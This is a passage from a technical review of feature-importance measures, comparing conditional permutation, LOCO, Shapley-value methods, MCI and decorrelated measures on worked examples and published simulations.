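If xj adds no information about y, then y adds none about xj, so the two replacements have the same distribution and are equally likely to give the larger loss. If xj does add information, the replacement that uses y tends to be closer to the original value and to give the smaller loss. A sign test or similar paired test can detect the difference. Since the test relies on the symmetry between the replacements, it can use the same examples that trained the predictor.

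If the analyst knows the exact expected value of xj given the other features, and given the other features together with y, the method controls false positives for each feature and the false discovery rate across all features, for any predictor and any sample size. In practice, the analyst has to estimate both expectations with regressions. The researchers prove that, with suitable regularisation, the two distributions of losses approach each other at a rate of 1/√n for irrelevant features. Controlling errors would require the estimated comparisons to keep the correct signs, which the researchers only conjecture.

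Simulations with 300 examples and 50 features support the conjecture. In one, the outcome depended only on a single feature and noise, and an irrelevant feature was a noisy copy of the relevant one. With five shuffles, semi-knockoffs detected the relevant feature more often than any competing method while controlling false positives. Semi-knockoffs test whether a feature matters but don't measure how much, so ranking features still requires Tj or another importance measure.

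### Universality and the other conditions

Conditional permutation applies to any trained predictor, but it needs a second model that describes each feature given the others. Hooker and colleagues state in their paper's title that variable importance "requires at least one more model".

LOCO requires the training data and the learning method as well as the trained predictor, so a bank that buys a finished credit score from a vendor cannot compute it. If the bank trained the reduced predictor with a different method, part of the difference in loss would come from the method and not from the missing feature. An analyst who wants to explain the score itself can avoid this problem with a different definition. *LUCID* (2026) defines LOCO as the loss between the reduced predictor's output and the full predictor's output. The bank can then train any flexible regression to predict the score from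 the other features, and with squared error the resulting LOCO value estimates Tj.

Neither procedure is universal with respect to features. Any function of the inputs, such as the product x1·x2, is fixed once the inputs are known, so it adds no information and both procedures give it zero importance. Conditional permutation also gives zero importance to a sensitive attribute that the designers left out of the predictor, however strongly the score depends on it through other inputs.

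The exact conditional measure does not change under any one-to-one recoding of a feature, but some estimates of it do. For example, shuffling the residuals of income gives different results from shuffling those of its logarithm. The algorithm based on normal scores avoids this for every increasing recoding, because it uses only percentiles. Under LOCO, the deleted feature's units cannot affect the retrained predictor, but the units of the remaining features can if the learning method is sensitive to scale, as ridge regression is.

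With the predictor's own output as the target, both measures meet the condition against arbitrary choice. For any two predictors s and s′,

|√Tj(s) − √Tj(s′)| ≤ sd(s − s′).

This follows from the triangle inequality, as it did for FIRM, because √Tj is the root mean square of what remains of the score after subtracting its average given the other features, and that subtraction is linear. In Example A, √T for x1 is 0.44 under the first predictor and 0.22 under the second, and for x2 it is 0 and 0.22. Both differences are about 0.22, just below the limit of 0.224.

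The measures also satisfy Dummy, but only because near copies all count as unimportant. The relative importances are still unstable, because x1 has all of the importance under one predictor and half of it under the other, however strong the correlation.

Zien and colleagues wanted correlated features to gain importance from each other, as they do under FIRM. Conditional permutation and LOCO also use the dependence between features, but they reduce the importance of correlated features instead. For s = x1, as the correlation between x1 and x2 rises from 0 to 1, the FIRM importance of x2 rises from 0 to 1, while the conditional permutation importance of x1 falls from 2 to 0.

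## Shapley-value importance

FIRM and LOCO treat correlated features in opposite ways. FIRM measures how much we learn about the score from a feature when we know nothing else, and LOCO measures how much the feature adds when we already know all the others. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over these two cases and those in between, where we know only some of the other features. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. For feature importance, the features are the team members, and the earnings are the quantity the analyst wants to explain, such as the variance of the score.

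The definition needs a value function v, which assigns a number v(U) to every set U of features and zero to the empty set. Put the features in some order and add them one at a time. The contribution of feature j is the rise in value when it joins the features already present, and its Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all possible orders. For d features, this average equals

Sh(j) = Σ [ v(U with j) − v(U) ] / ( d · C(d−1, |U|) ),

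where the sum runs over all sets U without j, |U| is the number of features in U, and C(d−1, |U|) is the number of sets of that size.

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties. The shares add up to the value of the full set. Two features that contribute equally to every set get equal shares. A feature that contributes nothing to any set gets zero. If one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares under those two. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) points out that uniqueness depends on this last property, additivity, and that adding two value functions has no clear meaning for feature importance.

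The proof also takes the value function as given. Analysts have to choose one, and different choices can give very different importances.

### SHAP, SAGE and Shapley effects

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which explains a single prediction. For an input x, the value of a set is the expected score given x's values for those features, minus the overall average:

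v(U) = E[ s(X) | XU = xU ] − E[ s(X) ].

In Example A with s = x1, an input with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 has an expected score of 2 if we know x1, with or without x2, and 0.9 if we know only x2. If x1 comes first, it contributes 2 and x2 contributes nothing. If x2 comes first, it contributes 0.9 and x1 contributes 1.1. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of 1.55 for x1 and 0.45 for x2, which add up to the score.

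SAGE describes importance across a whole data set. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the value of a set as the amount by which knowing its features reduces the expected loss:

v(U) = E[ L(y, E[s(X)]) ] − E[ L(y, E[s(X) | XU]) ].

SAGE values can also be computed by averaging the Shapley values for the loss on each example, but that took 100 to 10,000 times as many evaluations of the predictor. Because SAGE uses the actual outcomes, it can reveal faults in the data. When the researchers shifted the month by one in a bank marketing test set, the month's SAGE value fell well below normal.

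Shapley effects need no target. The value of a set is the variance of the score that its features explain:

v(U) = Var( E[s(X) | XU] ).

Shapley effects equal the SAGE values when the target is the predictor's own output and the loss is the squared error. Statisticians have long divided the R² of a linear regression in a similar way. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, trace that method to a 1980 textbook and argue for Shapley effects whenever inputs are dependent. Unlike an older way of dividing the variance, Shapley effects are never negative and work even when some combinations of values can't occur. For example, they can compare the importance of whether a sea turtle is male and whether it is carrying eggs, even though no male carries eggs.

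### Computing Shapley effects

For s = x1 in Example A, the score has variance 1. Knowing x1 explains all of it, and knowing x2 alone explains 0.9² = 0.81. In the order x1, x2, the contributions are 1 and 0. In the order x2, x1, x2 contributes 0.81 and x1 contributes 0.19. Averaging over the two orders gives (1 + 0.19)/2 = 0.595 for x1 and (0 + 0.81)/2 = 0.405 for x2. The same calculation applies to the other predictors.

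| Example | v(x1) | v(x2) | v(both) | Shapley effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, s = x1 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | (0.595, 0.405) |
| A, s = (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.9025 | 0.9025 | 0.95 | (0.475, 0.475) |
| B, s = x1 − x2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | (0.75, 0.25) |

With two features, each Shapley effect is the average of the squared FIRM value and the LOCO value Tj. In Example B, the suppressor x2 has a FIRM value of zero and a LOCO value of 0.5, so its Shapley effect is 0.25. With more features, the average also includes each feature's contributions to sets of intermediate size.

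Shapley effects also detect the exclusive-or of two fair bits. Neither bit alone explains any of the variance, but together they explain all 0.25 of it, so each has a Shapley effect of 0.125.

For s = x1 and correlation ρ between x1 and x2, Owen and Prieur derive Shapley values of 1 − ρ²/2 for x1 and ρ²/2 for x2. The unused feature x2 gains credit as the correlation grows, and at ρ = 1 the two features share the variance equally. Two features also get equal shares whenever they determine each other exactly. Owen and Prieur give the extreme example of s = 10⁶·x1 + x2 with x1 = 10⁶·x2. Although x1 has a far larger weight and variance, each feature gets half the credit because either one is enough to compute the score.

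### Drawing absent features independently

All these calculations use the conditional value function, which averages over the unknown features given the known ones. The marginal value function instead averages over the unknown features' own joint distribution, regardless of the values of the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent.

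Suppose we compute SAGE with the marginal value function and squared error, using the predictor's own output as the target. The importance of xj in a linear predictor s is then wj·Cov(xj, s). In Example A, the importances are (1, 0) for s = x1, so the unused feature gets zero, and (0.475, 0.475) for s = (x1 + x2)/2.

In Example B the result is (1, 0), even though the predictor uses x2. If we know only x2 and draw x1 independently, the average score is −x2. Its mean squared error is 2, twice the error of always predicting zero, so x2 contributes −1 when it comes first. It contributes 1 when it comes second, so its average contribution is 0. With other weights, the importance can be negative. An auditor who sees a zero from this version of SAGE therefore can't conclude that the predictor ignores the feature.

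For a single prediction of a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its weight times its distance from its mean. Analysts often average the absolute SHAP values over a data set to rank the features overall. When the features are normally distributed, this average is 0.80 times Friedman's sensitivity index. It gives (0.80, 0) and (0.40, 0.40) in Example A and (1.13, 0.80) in Example B. So a chart of mean absolute SHAP values can reproduce the ranking by weight and standard deviation, which does not account for correlation.

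### The dispute over absent features

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that a feature must get zero importance if the predictor does not use it. In their example, two bits are always equal and the predictor returns the first. When both bits are 1, the predictor's output is 0.5 above its average. The conditional value function splits this difference equally between the bits, while the marginal one assigns all of it to the first bit.

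Janzing and colleagues give a causal argument for the marginal value function. The inputs of a program cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the real-world quantities that the inputs describe. To find the effect of an input, we should therefore set it to a value and leave the other inputs as they were. Setting x1 doesn't affect x2, so x2 keeps its ordinary distribution, and averaging over that distribution gives the marginal value function. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal sampling only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation right and the definition wrong, and they warn against trying to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

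Covert and colleagues give three reasons for using conditional expectations. First, of all functions of the known features, the conditional expectation has the smallest mean squared distance from the full score. Any other substitute can exaggerate the harm of losing a feature, as the squared error of 2 in Example B shows. Second, if the predictor is optimal for all the features, its conditional expectation is optimal for the known ones, so the importances also describe the data. Third, the conditional version evaluates the predictor only on realistic inputs. However, their algorithm and all their experiments drew absent features from the marginal distribution because the conditional one was too hard to sample. They call this undesirable and hope later work will make it unnecessary.

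Unrealistic inputs produced the SHAP value of 448 for a house in the Boston housing data with a predicted price of 6. Someone can also exploit such inputs deliberately. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which Slack and colleagues built predictors that discriminate illegally among real applicants but behave differently on the artificial rows that SHAP generates, so the explanations made the predictors look fair.

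The causal argument is convincing if we want to know what happens when someone changes one input to the predictor. It does not help an auditor who is looking for indirect reliance on a sensitive attribute. Covert and colleagues note that marginal sampling can give race an importance of zero even if the predictor depends on zip code.

Chen and colleagues therefore argue that the choice depends on whether the analyst wants to explain the model or the data. They also fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health-survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The marginal value function gave body mass index zero importance, while the conditional one gave it some credit and lowered the importance of the other features. They also found that analysts can spread credit by changing the model instead of the value function.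 On the gene data, an elastic net divided its weight among correlated genes, so the marginal Shapley values spread credit among them too.

Some researchers object to spreading credit across correlated features even when the goal is to explain the data. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, propose a minimal axiom that a feature should have zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what all the other features provide. They simulated an outcome proportional to one feature and included a second, irrelevant feature that had a correlation of 0.6 with the first. SAGE gave the irrelevant feature clear importance, and by the formula above its exact share is 18% of the variance. The researchers regard this as a false discovery.

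Spreading credit among correlated features was an advantage in the gene experiment, probably because the lasso had dropped some causal genes in favour of correlated neighbours, and spreading gave those genes credit again. If the predictor already uses the right feature, spreading can only give credit to wrong ones.

### The uniqueness result

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that researchers have applied Shapley's theorem to many value functions and obtained a different "unique" answer from each. Some researchers retrain the predictor on every subset of features, some use conditional expectations, some draw every absent feature independently, and some replace absent features with fixed baseline values. The paper is replying to supporters of Shapley values, who often cite the theorem as proof that theirs is the only fair method.

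The axioms apply to the value function v, not to the predictor s. The axiom about useless features gives zero importance to a feature that never changes v. Under conditional expectations, a feature can change v without appearing in s, because it is correlated with a feature that does. Conditional expectations are also linear, so the importances for a sum of two predictors equal the sums of the importances for each if the set of features stays fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi report a failure of linearity, but in their example they explain each predictor with only the feature it uses, and the sum with both.

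Baseline Shapley replaces absent features with the values of a chosen reference case. It is provably the only method that satisfies five axioms about the predictor itself, including invariance to a change of units or zero point. The analyst can choose a baseline that suits the purpose of the explanation. For example, a bank explaining a rejected loan application can use a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. But the theorem holds for a given baseline, so the analyst must still choose one, and the inputs that combine actual and baseline values may still be unrealistic.

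### Estimation and its cost

Exact conditional Shapley values require a conditional distribution for every set of known features, which means about a million sets for 20 features. Sampling random orders reduces the number of sets to evaluate, and Covert and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimates falls in inverse proportion to the number of samples. Sampling orders doesn't help with estimating the conditional averages themselves.

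The obvious estimate is the average score over the training examples that match the input on the known features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can fail badly with continuous data. If no other example shares any of the input's values, any one feature is enough to identify the input. The first feature then gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives every feature equal importance, whatever the predictor does. Their example is a lasso model that used only three of ten features, trained on data from 442 diabetes patients. The matching method gave credit to the seven unused features, and a tiny amount of noise in the data would have made all ten equally important. Averaging over similar examples instead of exact matches reduces the problem, but the importances then depend on how similar the examples have to be.

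Other estimates rely on a model of the features. For a linear predictor with normally distributed features, Chen and colleagues isolated the exponential part of the calculation in two matrices that don't depend on the input, so an analyst can compute them once and then explain each prediction with little computation. When Chen and colleagues approximated the values by sampling, stronger correlations slowed convergence. For tree ensembles, a version of the TreeSHAP algorithm approximates conditional averages using the training examples in each leaf. It is fast, but Kumar and colleagues note that it can't assign importance to features the trees don't use, since the trees contain no information about them. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) shows that if the predictor itself is slow, as with an engineering simulation, a fast statistical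 approximation of it can make Shapley effects practical to compute.

Recent papers have not removed the difficulty. Sarpong and Commey still list having to estimate conditional expectations as the drawback of keeping inputs realistic, and they ask studies to state which value function they used. Reyero Lobo and colleagues repeat Verdinelli and Wasserman's criticism that every Shapley value depends on all sets of features, even though some sets are bound to give poor estimates.

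It is also unclear how much the extra computation helps in practice. Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of random subsets of features from five data sets and checked how well the total importance of each subset predicted the model's performance. SAGE had the highest correlation on three data sets, but its lead over the next-best method was never more than 0.002. Deleting one feature at a time and retraining did much worse on the two data sets with the most features. On images of handwritten digits, its correlation was −0.45, against 0.49 for both SAGE and permutation importance. These results are for marginal sampling, so they provide little evidence about the conditional version.

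### Credit dilution

Suppose a data set contains k exact copies of a feature and the score depends on nothing else. Any one copy explains the whole variance, so whichever comes first in an ordering gets all the credit. Each copy comes first in 1/k of the orderings, so its share of the variance is 1/k. FIRM, by contrast, would give every copy full importance.

Dilution can change rankings. Let s = x1 + 0.5·x3, with independent standard normal features. The Shapley effects are 1 for x1 and 0.25 for x3. If the data contain five copies of x1 instead of one, each copy gets 0.2 and ranks below x3. A biologist who suspects a particular mechanism and measures many proteins related to it would make each protein look less important.

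In this example, the five copies together keep a total importance of 1, but in general the total can change. Kumar and colleagues show that this happens because each of two features comes first in half of the orders, but once one is copied, the other comes first in only a third. In Example A with s = x1, adding a copy of x2 lowers the importance of x1 from 0.595 to 0.46 and gives the two copies of x2 0.27 each. The two copies together now have more importance than x1, even though the predictor uses only x1. The importances therefore depend on which columns are included, and Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same predictor could disagree for this reason alone.

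As a remedy, Frye and colleagues propose averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If x2 is an effect of x1, x1 always comes first and gets all the credit in Example A, however many copies of x2 there are. But this requires knowing which feature is the cause, and the results depend on what the analyst assumes.

### Marginal Contribution Feature Importance

Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, respond to dilution by replacing the average with the maximum. Their measure, MCI, is the largest contribution that a feature makes to any set of other features:

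MCI(j) = maximum over all U of [ v(U with j) − v(U) ].

MCI is designed to explain data, so v(U) is the predictive power of the best predictor that uses only the features in U. The motivating example has three features that are independent fair bits, and an outcome that is true when f1 and at least one of f2 and f3 are true. Measured in bits of information, the Shapley values are 0.65 for f1 and 0.15 for each of the others. Adding three copies of f1 lowers its value to 0.15 and raises f2 and f3 to 0.18, so the most important feature becomes one of the least important. MCI does not change, because a set with two copies of a feature has the same value as a set with one, so a copy creates no new contributions.

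Catav and colleagues derive the maximum from three axioms. A feature's importance must be at least what it adds to all the other features. Removing other features from the data must never increase it. And the measure must be the smallest that satisfies these two requirements.

With explained variance as the value function, MCI can be calculated from the table of Shapley effects. For s = x1 in Example A, x1 contributes at most 1 and x2 at most 0.81, so MCI is (1, 0.81). For s = (x1 + x2)/2, it is (0.9025, 0.9025). Both equal the squared FIRM values. In Example B, x1 contributes 0.5 alone and 1 after x2, while x2 contributes 0 alone and 0.5 after x1, so MCI is (1, 0.5). Unlike FIRM, MCI can therefore detect a feature that matters only in combination with others. It also identifies the set in which the feature contributes most, which may suggest an explanation.

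MCI values don't add up to the total, so they can't be read as shares of it. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) objects to the requirement that a feature's importance be at least the gain from adding the feature to all the others. It argues that when a feature only removes noise from another, only the other should get credit for explaining the data. By that standard, the 0.5 for x2 in Example B is a mistake.

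MCI is also hard to estimate, because an exact calculation has to consider every set of features in the worst case. Sampling only some of the sets gives a lower bound on the true maximum. Random errors in v bias the estimate upward, because a maximum over many noisy contributions tends to select ones that are too high by chance. An irrelevant feature can therefore get a positive MCI because there are many sets to try. An average is less vulnerable, since errors in different directions partly cancel.

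### Shapley values and the four conditions

Shapley values work for any predictor. The marginal value function covers only input variables and gives zero to those the predictor doesn't use. The conditional value function also covers any function of the inputs, because an analyst can add it as another feature, but adding it changes the importance of the others. In the exclusive-or example, each bit gets 0.125. If we add the feature "the bits differ", it gets 0.167 and each bit falls to 0.042. FIRM can score a new feature without changing the other scores, so its universality is more useful. With MCI, adding a feature can raise the values of the others but never lower them.

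Recoding a feature one-to-one does not change exact Shapley effects or SAGE values, provided the predictor's scores stay the same. Covert and colleagues give the example of gene counts and their logarithms, and show that this also holds under marginal sampling.

Conditional Shapley effects meet the condition against arbitrary choice. Each contribution is the mean square of the change in the conditional expected score when feature j becomes known. This change is linear in the score, so the root of the average contribution obeys the triangle inequality, and for any two predictors

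|√Sh(j; s) − √Sh(j; s′)| ≤ sd(s − s′).

The same bound holds for MCI with explained variance. In Example A, the roots differ by 0.08 for x1 and 0.05 for x2, well below the bound of 0.22. As the correlation approaches 1, the Shapley effects of both predictors approach (0.5, 0.5), so the relative importances also converge, unlike under conditional permutation. With the marginal value function, SAGE still gives (1, 0) for one predictor and (0.5, 0.5) for the other in that limit, so it fails the condition. Dilution is a separate source of arbitrariness, because conditional Shapley effects depend on how many copies of a feature someone put in the data, even though they don't depend on which copy the predictor uses.

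Conditional Shapley effects also use the dependence between features, but not quite as Zien and colleagues wanted. In Example A with s = x1, raising the correlation from 0 to 1 raises the importance of x2 from 0 to 0.5 and lowers that of x1 from 1 to 0.5. The shares must add up to the variance of the score, so one feature's share can grow only if others shrink. MCI does not have this constraint, so the importance of x2 rises to 1 while that of x1 stays at 1, as under FIRM.

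## Measures that remove the correlation first

When features are independent and the score is a sum of functions of one feature each, most of the disagreement between importance measures disappears. A feature's squared FIRM value, its LOCO value, its Shapley effect and half its permutation importance all equal the variance of its term in the sum. This suggests removing the dependence first and then measuring importance. An analyst can imagine a distribution in which the features are independent, transform the features into independent ones, or reweight the training examples.

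### Decorrelated LOCO

LOCO approaches zero for a feature that the others nearly determine, however strongly the outcome depends on it. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, call this correlation bias. Their decorrelated LOCO is the value LOCO would have if the feature were independent of the others and the outcome depended on the features in the same way as before. For a score s, the calculation is:

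1. Fix the other features at their values in a real row.
2. Draw the feature from its own distribution, ignoring the rest of the row, and compute the variance of the score over these draws.
3. Average this variance over all rows.

For a linear score, the result is the squared weight times the feature's variance. This gives (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) in Example A and (2, 1) in Example B, each half the corresponding permutation importance.

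As with conditional permutation and LOCO, the factor of two arises because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw. In permutation importance, one of the two draws is the row's real value of the feature, which can be correlated with the rest of the row. This correlation does not matter if the feature does not interact with the others, because the rest of the row then cancels out of the difference. If the feature does interact with them, decorrelated LOCO can differ from half the permutation importance. For s = x1·x2 with standard normal features and correlation ρ, decorrelated LOCO is 1 for each feature, while half the permutation importance is 1 + ρ², or 1.81 at ρ = 0.9.

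Verdinelli and Wasserman later made insensitivity to correlation an axiom. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that whether a measure needs this property depends on what one thinks importance should capture. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives how correlation affects LOCO and permutation importance but doesn't argue for either view. Another of Verdinelli and Wasserman's axioms requires a feature's importance in a linear model to equal its squared coefficient. The squared coefficient depends on the feature's units, so this axiom is compatible with invariance to rescaling only if the analyst standardises the features first.

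Verdinelli and Wasserman want to describe the unknown relationship behind the data rather than a fixed predictor. This requires accurate predictions for combinations of values that rarely occur, so the problem of extrapolation returns. In four simulated examples with 10,000 observations each, their random-forest confidence intervals contained the true value in 75%, 0%, 21% and 5% of the runs.

The intervals improved when the researchers assumed that the outcome depends linearly on the feature and on its product with each of the other features. With additive models for the remaining relationships, coverage was 85% to 98%. With forests it was only 30% in one example, and with linear regressions the method failed completely in another.

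If two features are exact copies, the data cannot separate their effects, and the interval for decorrelated LOCO is infinitely wide. *Feature Importance* (2023), a follow-up by the same two statisticians, treats this as the right answer. Correlation changes what LOCO and Shapley values measure, but not what decorrelated LOCO measures. The infinite width shows that the data cannot determine that quantity.

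### Disentangled Feature Importance

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, remove the correlation and then put it back. They want to know which measured features carry the predictive signal, even when several features share it. Their measure, DFI, has three steps:

1. Map the features to the same number of latent coordinates, which are artificial variables constructed to be independent.
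2. Compute the unnormalised total Sobol index T of each latent coordinate.
3. Return these values to the original features, weighting each by the squared rate at which the feature changes with the latent coordinate.

For normally distributed features with covariance matrix Σ, the latent coordinates are Z = Σ^(−1/2)·x. Here Σ^(1/2) is the root of the covariance matrix, the symmetric matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. Feature l then receives

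DFI(l) = Σj (Σ^(1/2))jl² · T(Zj),

where the first Σ on the right denotes a sum over the latent coordinates. For a linear score with weights w, T(Zj) is the square of the j-th entry of Σ^(1/2)·w.

In Example A the root has 0.847 on the diagonal and 0.531 off it, so

x1 = 0.847·Z1 + 0.531·Z2 and x2 = 0.531·Z1 + 0.847·Z2.

For s = x1, the latent importances are 0.847² = 0.718 and 0.531² = 0.282. The last step uses the same squares as weights. Feature x1 gets 0.718·0.718 + 0.282·0.282 = 0.595, and x2 gets 0.282·0.718 + 0.718·0.282 = 0.405. The two values add up to 1, the variance of the score.

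These are also the Shapley effects. The two measures agree for every linear score of two standardised normal features, including s = (x1 + x2)/2, where both give 0.475 to each feature. They can differ when there are three features. For s = x1 and pairwise correlations of 0.5, DFI gives (0.796, 0.102, 0.102) and the Shapley effects are (0.806, 0.097, 0.097).

DFI's values depend on whether the features are standardised. In Example B, DFI gives (0.75, 0.25) if we first divide each feature by its standard deviation. With the raw features it gives (1.48, 0.32), which adds up to more than the score's variance of 1.

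Unlike shuffling the original features, DFI keeps the feature values realistic, because its latent coordinates are independent and redrawing one leaves their joint distribution unchanged. It also avoids retraining the predictor for each feature.

### The choice of latent coordinates

Many sets of independent coordinates can represent the same features, and the importances depend on which set is used. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and describe DFI as a family of measures. By default they use optimal transport, which pairs the features with independent normal coordinates so that the average squared distance between them is small. A penalty smooths the pairing and makes it unique. For normal features, the pairing approaches the symmetric root as the penalty shrinks to zero.

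They also discuss the Knothe–Rosenblatt map, which builds the coordinates one at a time. For s = x1 in Example A, starting from x1 gives importances of (1, 0.81), which are the squared FIRM values. Starting from x2 gives (0.69, 0.81), which ranks x2 above x1 although the predictor uses only x1.

The same ambiguity arises when two features are exact copies. In an example from Du and colleagues, one latent coordinate equals both copies, and each copy receives the full variance of the score, whereas the formula with the symmetric root gives each copy half.

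Using derivatives in the last step causes a further problem, because steepness then counts as importance, as it does in Friedman's index. In another of their examples, the features are a variable U and its standardised square, and U is the first latent coordinate. If U is standard normal and the score is U, their formula gives U an importance of 1 and the square an importance of 2. Yet the square does not help predict the score, because it carries no information about the sign of U. Its FIRM value, LOCO value and Shapley effect are all zero.

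### DFI in simulations and on HIV data

Du and colleagues compared DFI with Shapley values and three versions of LOCO in four simulated problems, using random forests of 500 trees. Each problem had 2,000 observations and 100 repetitions. In one of them, y was 5·x1 plus noise, and only x1 and x2 were correlated among ten normal features. At a correlation of 0.8, the exact importances are:

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
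|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 9 | 0 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 25 | 0 |
| Shapley effects | 17 | 8 |
| DFI | 17 | 8 |

The estimates followed this pattern. Decorrelated LOCO, Shapley values and DFI all gave x1 at least 16, but only Shapley values and DFI gave x2 any credit. The third version of LOCO, normalised LOCO, divides by the part of a feature's variance that the other features don't explain. Its estimate for x1 also fell under strong correlation. *Feature Importance* shows that normalised LOCO equals decorrelated LOCO for a linear outcome, so the forests probably caused the drop. DFI and Shapley effects have identical exact values here, so this problem gives no reason to prefer either.

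In a second problem, y was 5·cos(x1) + 5·cos(x2) plus noise. DFI's total importance stayed close to the variance of the signal, while the totals for the Shapley values and the LOCO variants fell well short. Du and colleagues count this in DFI's favour, but exact Shapley effects always add up to the signal variance, which is 16.2 at a correlation of 0.8, so the Shapley shortfall was an estimation error. The exact DFI total is about 22.8, because each latent coordinate affects both cosines and DFI counts the resulting interaction once for each coordinate. A DFI total near 16.2 would therefore be too low by DFI's own definition.

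In another problem, the sign of x3 determined which product of features applied. DFI recovered the ranking that its formula predicts at both correlations tested, 0.2 and 0.8. This checks the estimator but gives no reason to prefer DFI's definition of importance.

In the remaining problem, y was 5·x1 plus noise and x2 was 3·x1² plus noise. Because x1 is equally likely to be positive or negative, the best prediction of y from x2 alone is always zero. The exact Shapley effect of x2 is also zero. Even so, both DFI and the Shapley estimates gave x2 some importance. Du and colleagues defend this by arguing that x2 reveals the size of x1.

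DFI's 90% confidence intervals contained the true value in 90% to 100% of cases, but the reported figures cover only irrelevant features that were independent of everything else.

Du and colleagues also analysed 611 HIV viruses, using 832 features in 14 groups to predict resistance to the antibody VRC01. The highest-ranking groups described the antibody's binding site, positions that vary with it, and sugars attached to the virus. Williamson and colleagues had earlier identified the same biology with a different measure. DFI also showed that the groups for the binding site, a neighbouring receptor site and the exposed surface shared much of their importance. Nobody knows the true importances in these data, so the analysis cannot show whether DFI divided the importance correctly.

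### Local sample weighting

Correlation can also mislead a learning method during training. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) simulated an outcome equal to x1 + x2 plus noise. x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and three irrelevant features each had a correlation of 0.8 with both. Each irrelevant feature therefore had a correlation of 0.92 with x1 + x2, compared with 0.87 for x1 and x2 themselves. A random forest's standard importance, based on how much each feature's splits reduce the error, ranked the irrelevant features highest. FIRM applied to the score x1 + x2 would also rank them highest.

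Their remedy gives each training example a weight of

p(xj) / p(xj | all other features),

the overall probability of the feature's value divided by its probability given the rest of the row. Suppose two fair bits agree 80% of the time. Rows in which they agree get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the others get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In the weighted data, all four combinations are equally common and the bits are independent.

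If the score is x1, its average in the original data rises from 0.2 to 0.8 as x2 goes from 0 to 1. In the weighted data, the average is 0.5 for both values of x2, so x2 appears to have no effect. If the score is 5·x1 − 3·x2, the original average is 1 for both values of x2, so FIRM gives x2 zero importance, but the weighted average falls by 3 as x2 goes from 0 to 1. These weighted averages are the partial dependence curve, so computing FIRM on the weighted data would give the measure in the vip package.

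Fröhlich and colleagues built the weights into two learning methods. In a random forest, each split uses separate weights for each candidate feature and chooses the feature that reduces the weighted squared error by the largest proportion. In a neural network, each training step picks one feature, with probability proportional to its current importance, and draws a batch of examples using that feature's weights.

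Weighting reduces the effective sample size, because a few examples with large weights can dominate. A standard formula for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which for the two bits gives 64% of the real number of examples. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.5 or more, the exact weights have infinite variance, so in Example A the effective share of the data would shrink towards zero as the sample grew. Fröhlich and colleagues cap the largest weights to keep this share above a chosen minimum, which is 25% in their forest experiments. The cap protects accuracy but leaves some of the correlation in place.

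They compared weighted and ordinary forests on seven outcome formulas, with 250 repetitions per setting. The hardest cases had two relevant features that were both strongly correlated with the same irrelevant one. For the outcome x1 + x2 with 5,000 examples and 100 discrete features, weighting raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.417 to 0.999. A value of 1 means that every relevant feature ranks above every irrelevant one, and 0.417 results when one irrelevant feature ranks first and the two relevant ones follow. With continuous features, the area rose only to 0.656. The R² of the two kinds of forest on ordinary test data never differed by more than 0.018.

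The gain for neural networks was small, at most from 0.970 to 0.983, and ordinary test accuracy fell slightly on two of the three formulas. The experiments compared weighted training only with standard training, so they do not show whether weighted training identifies relevant features better than conditional permutation or decorrelated LOCO.

Local sample weighting is not universal, because it produces a new predictor instead of explaining an existing one. A bank that used it would learn which features matter in the reweighted forest, not in the credit score it already uses. The learning method must also accept weights that change during training. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that the weights could be combined with importance measures that do not change training, but did not test this.

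### Using the correlation or erasing it

Decorrelated LOCO and local sample weighting are meant to remove the correlation between features. Like permutation importance, decorrelated LOCO therefore assigns zero importance to any feature the predictor does not use and fails the condition against arbitrary choice.

DFI uses the correlation when it returns importance to the original features, so an unused feature can receive credit. With standardised normal features and the symmetric root, DFI also meets the condition against arbitrary choice:

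|√DFI(l; s) − √DFI(l; s′)| ≤ sd(s − s′).

The bound follows from the triangle inequality, because the squared entries for each feature add up to 1 and no latent coordinate's importance can exceed the variance of the score.

DFI works for any predictor if the analyst uses the predictor's output as the target, but it scores only the columns in the data. Adding a product such as x1·x2 as a new column changes the latent coordinates, and so changes the importance of the other features. Replacing income with its logarithm can also change the result, even after standardising, because the transport distances and the derivatives both depend on the scale.

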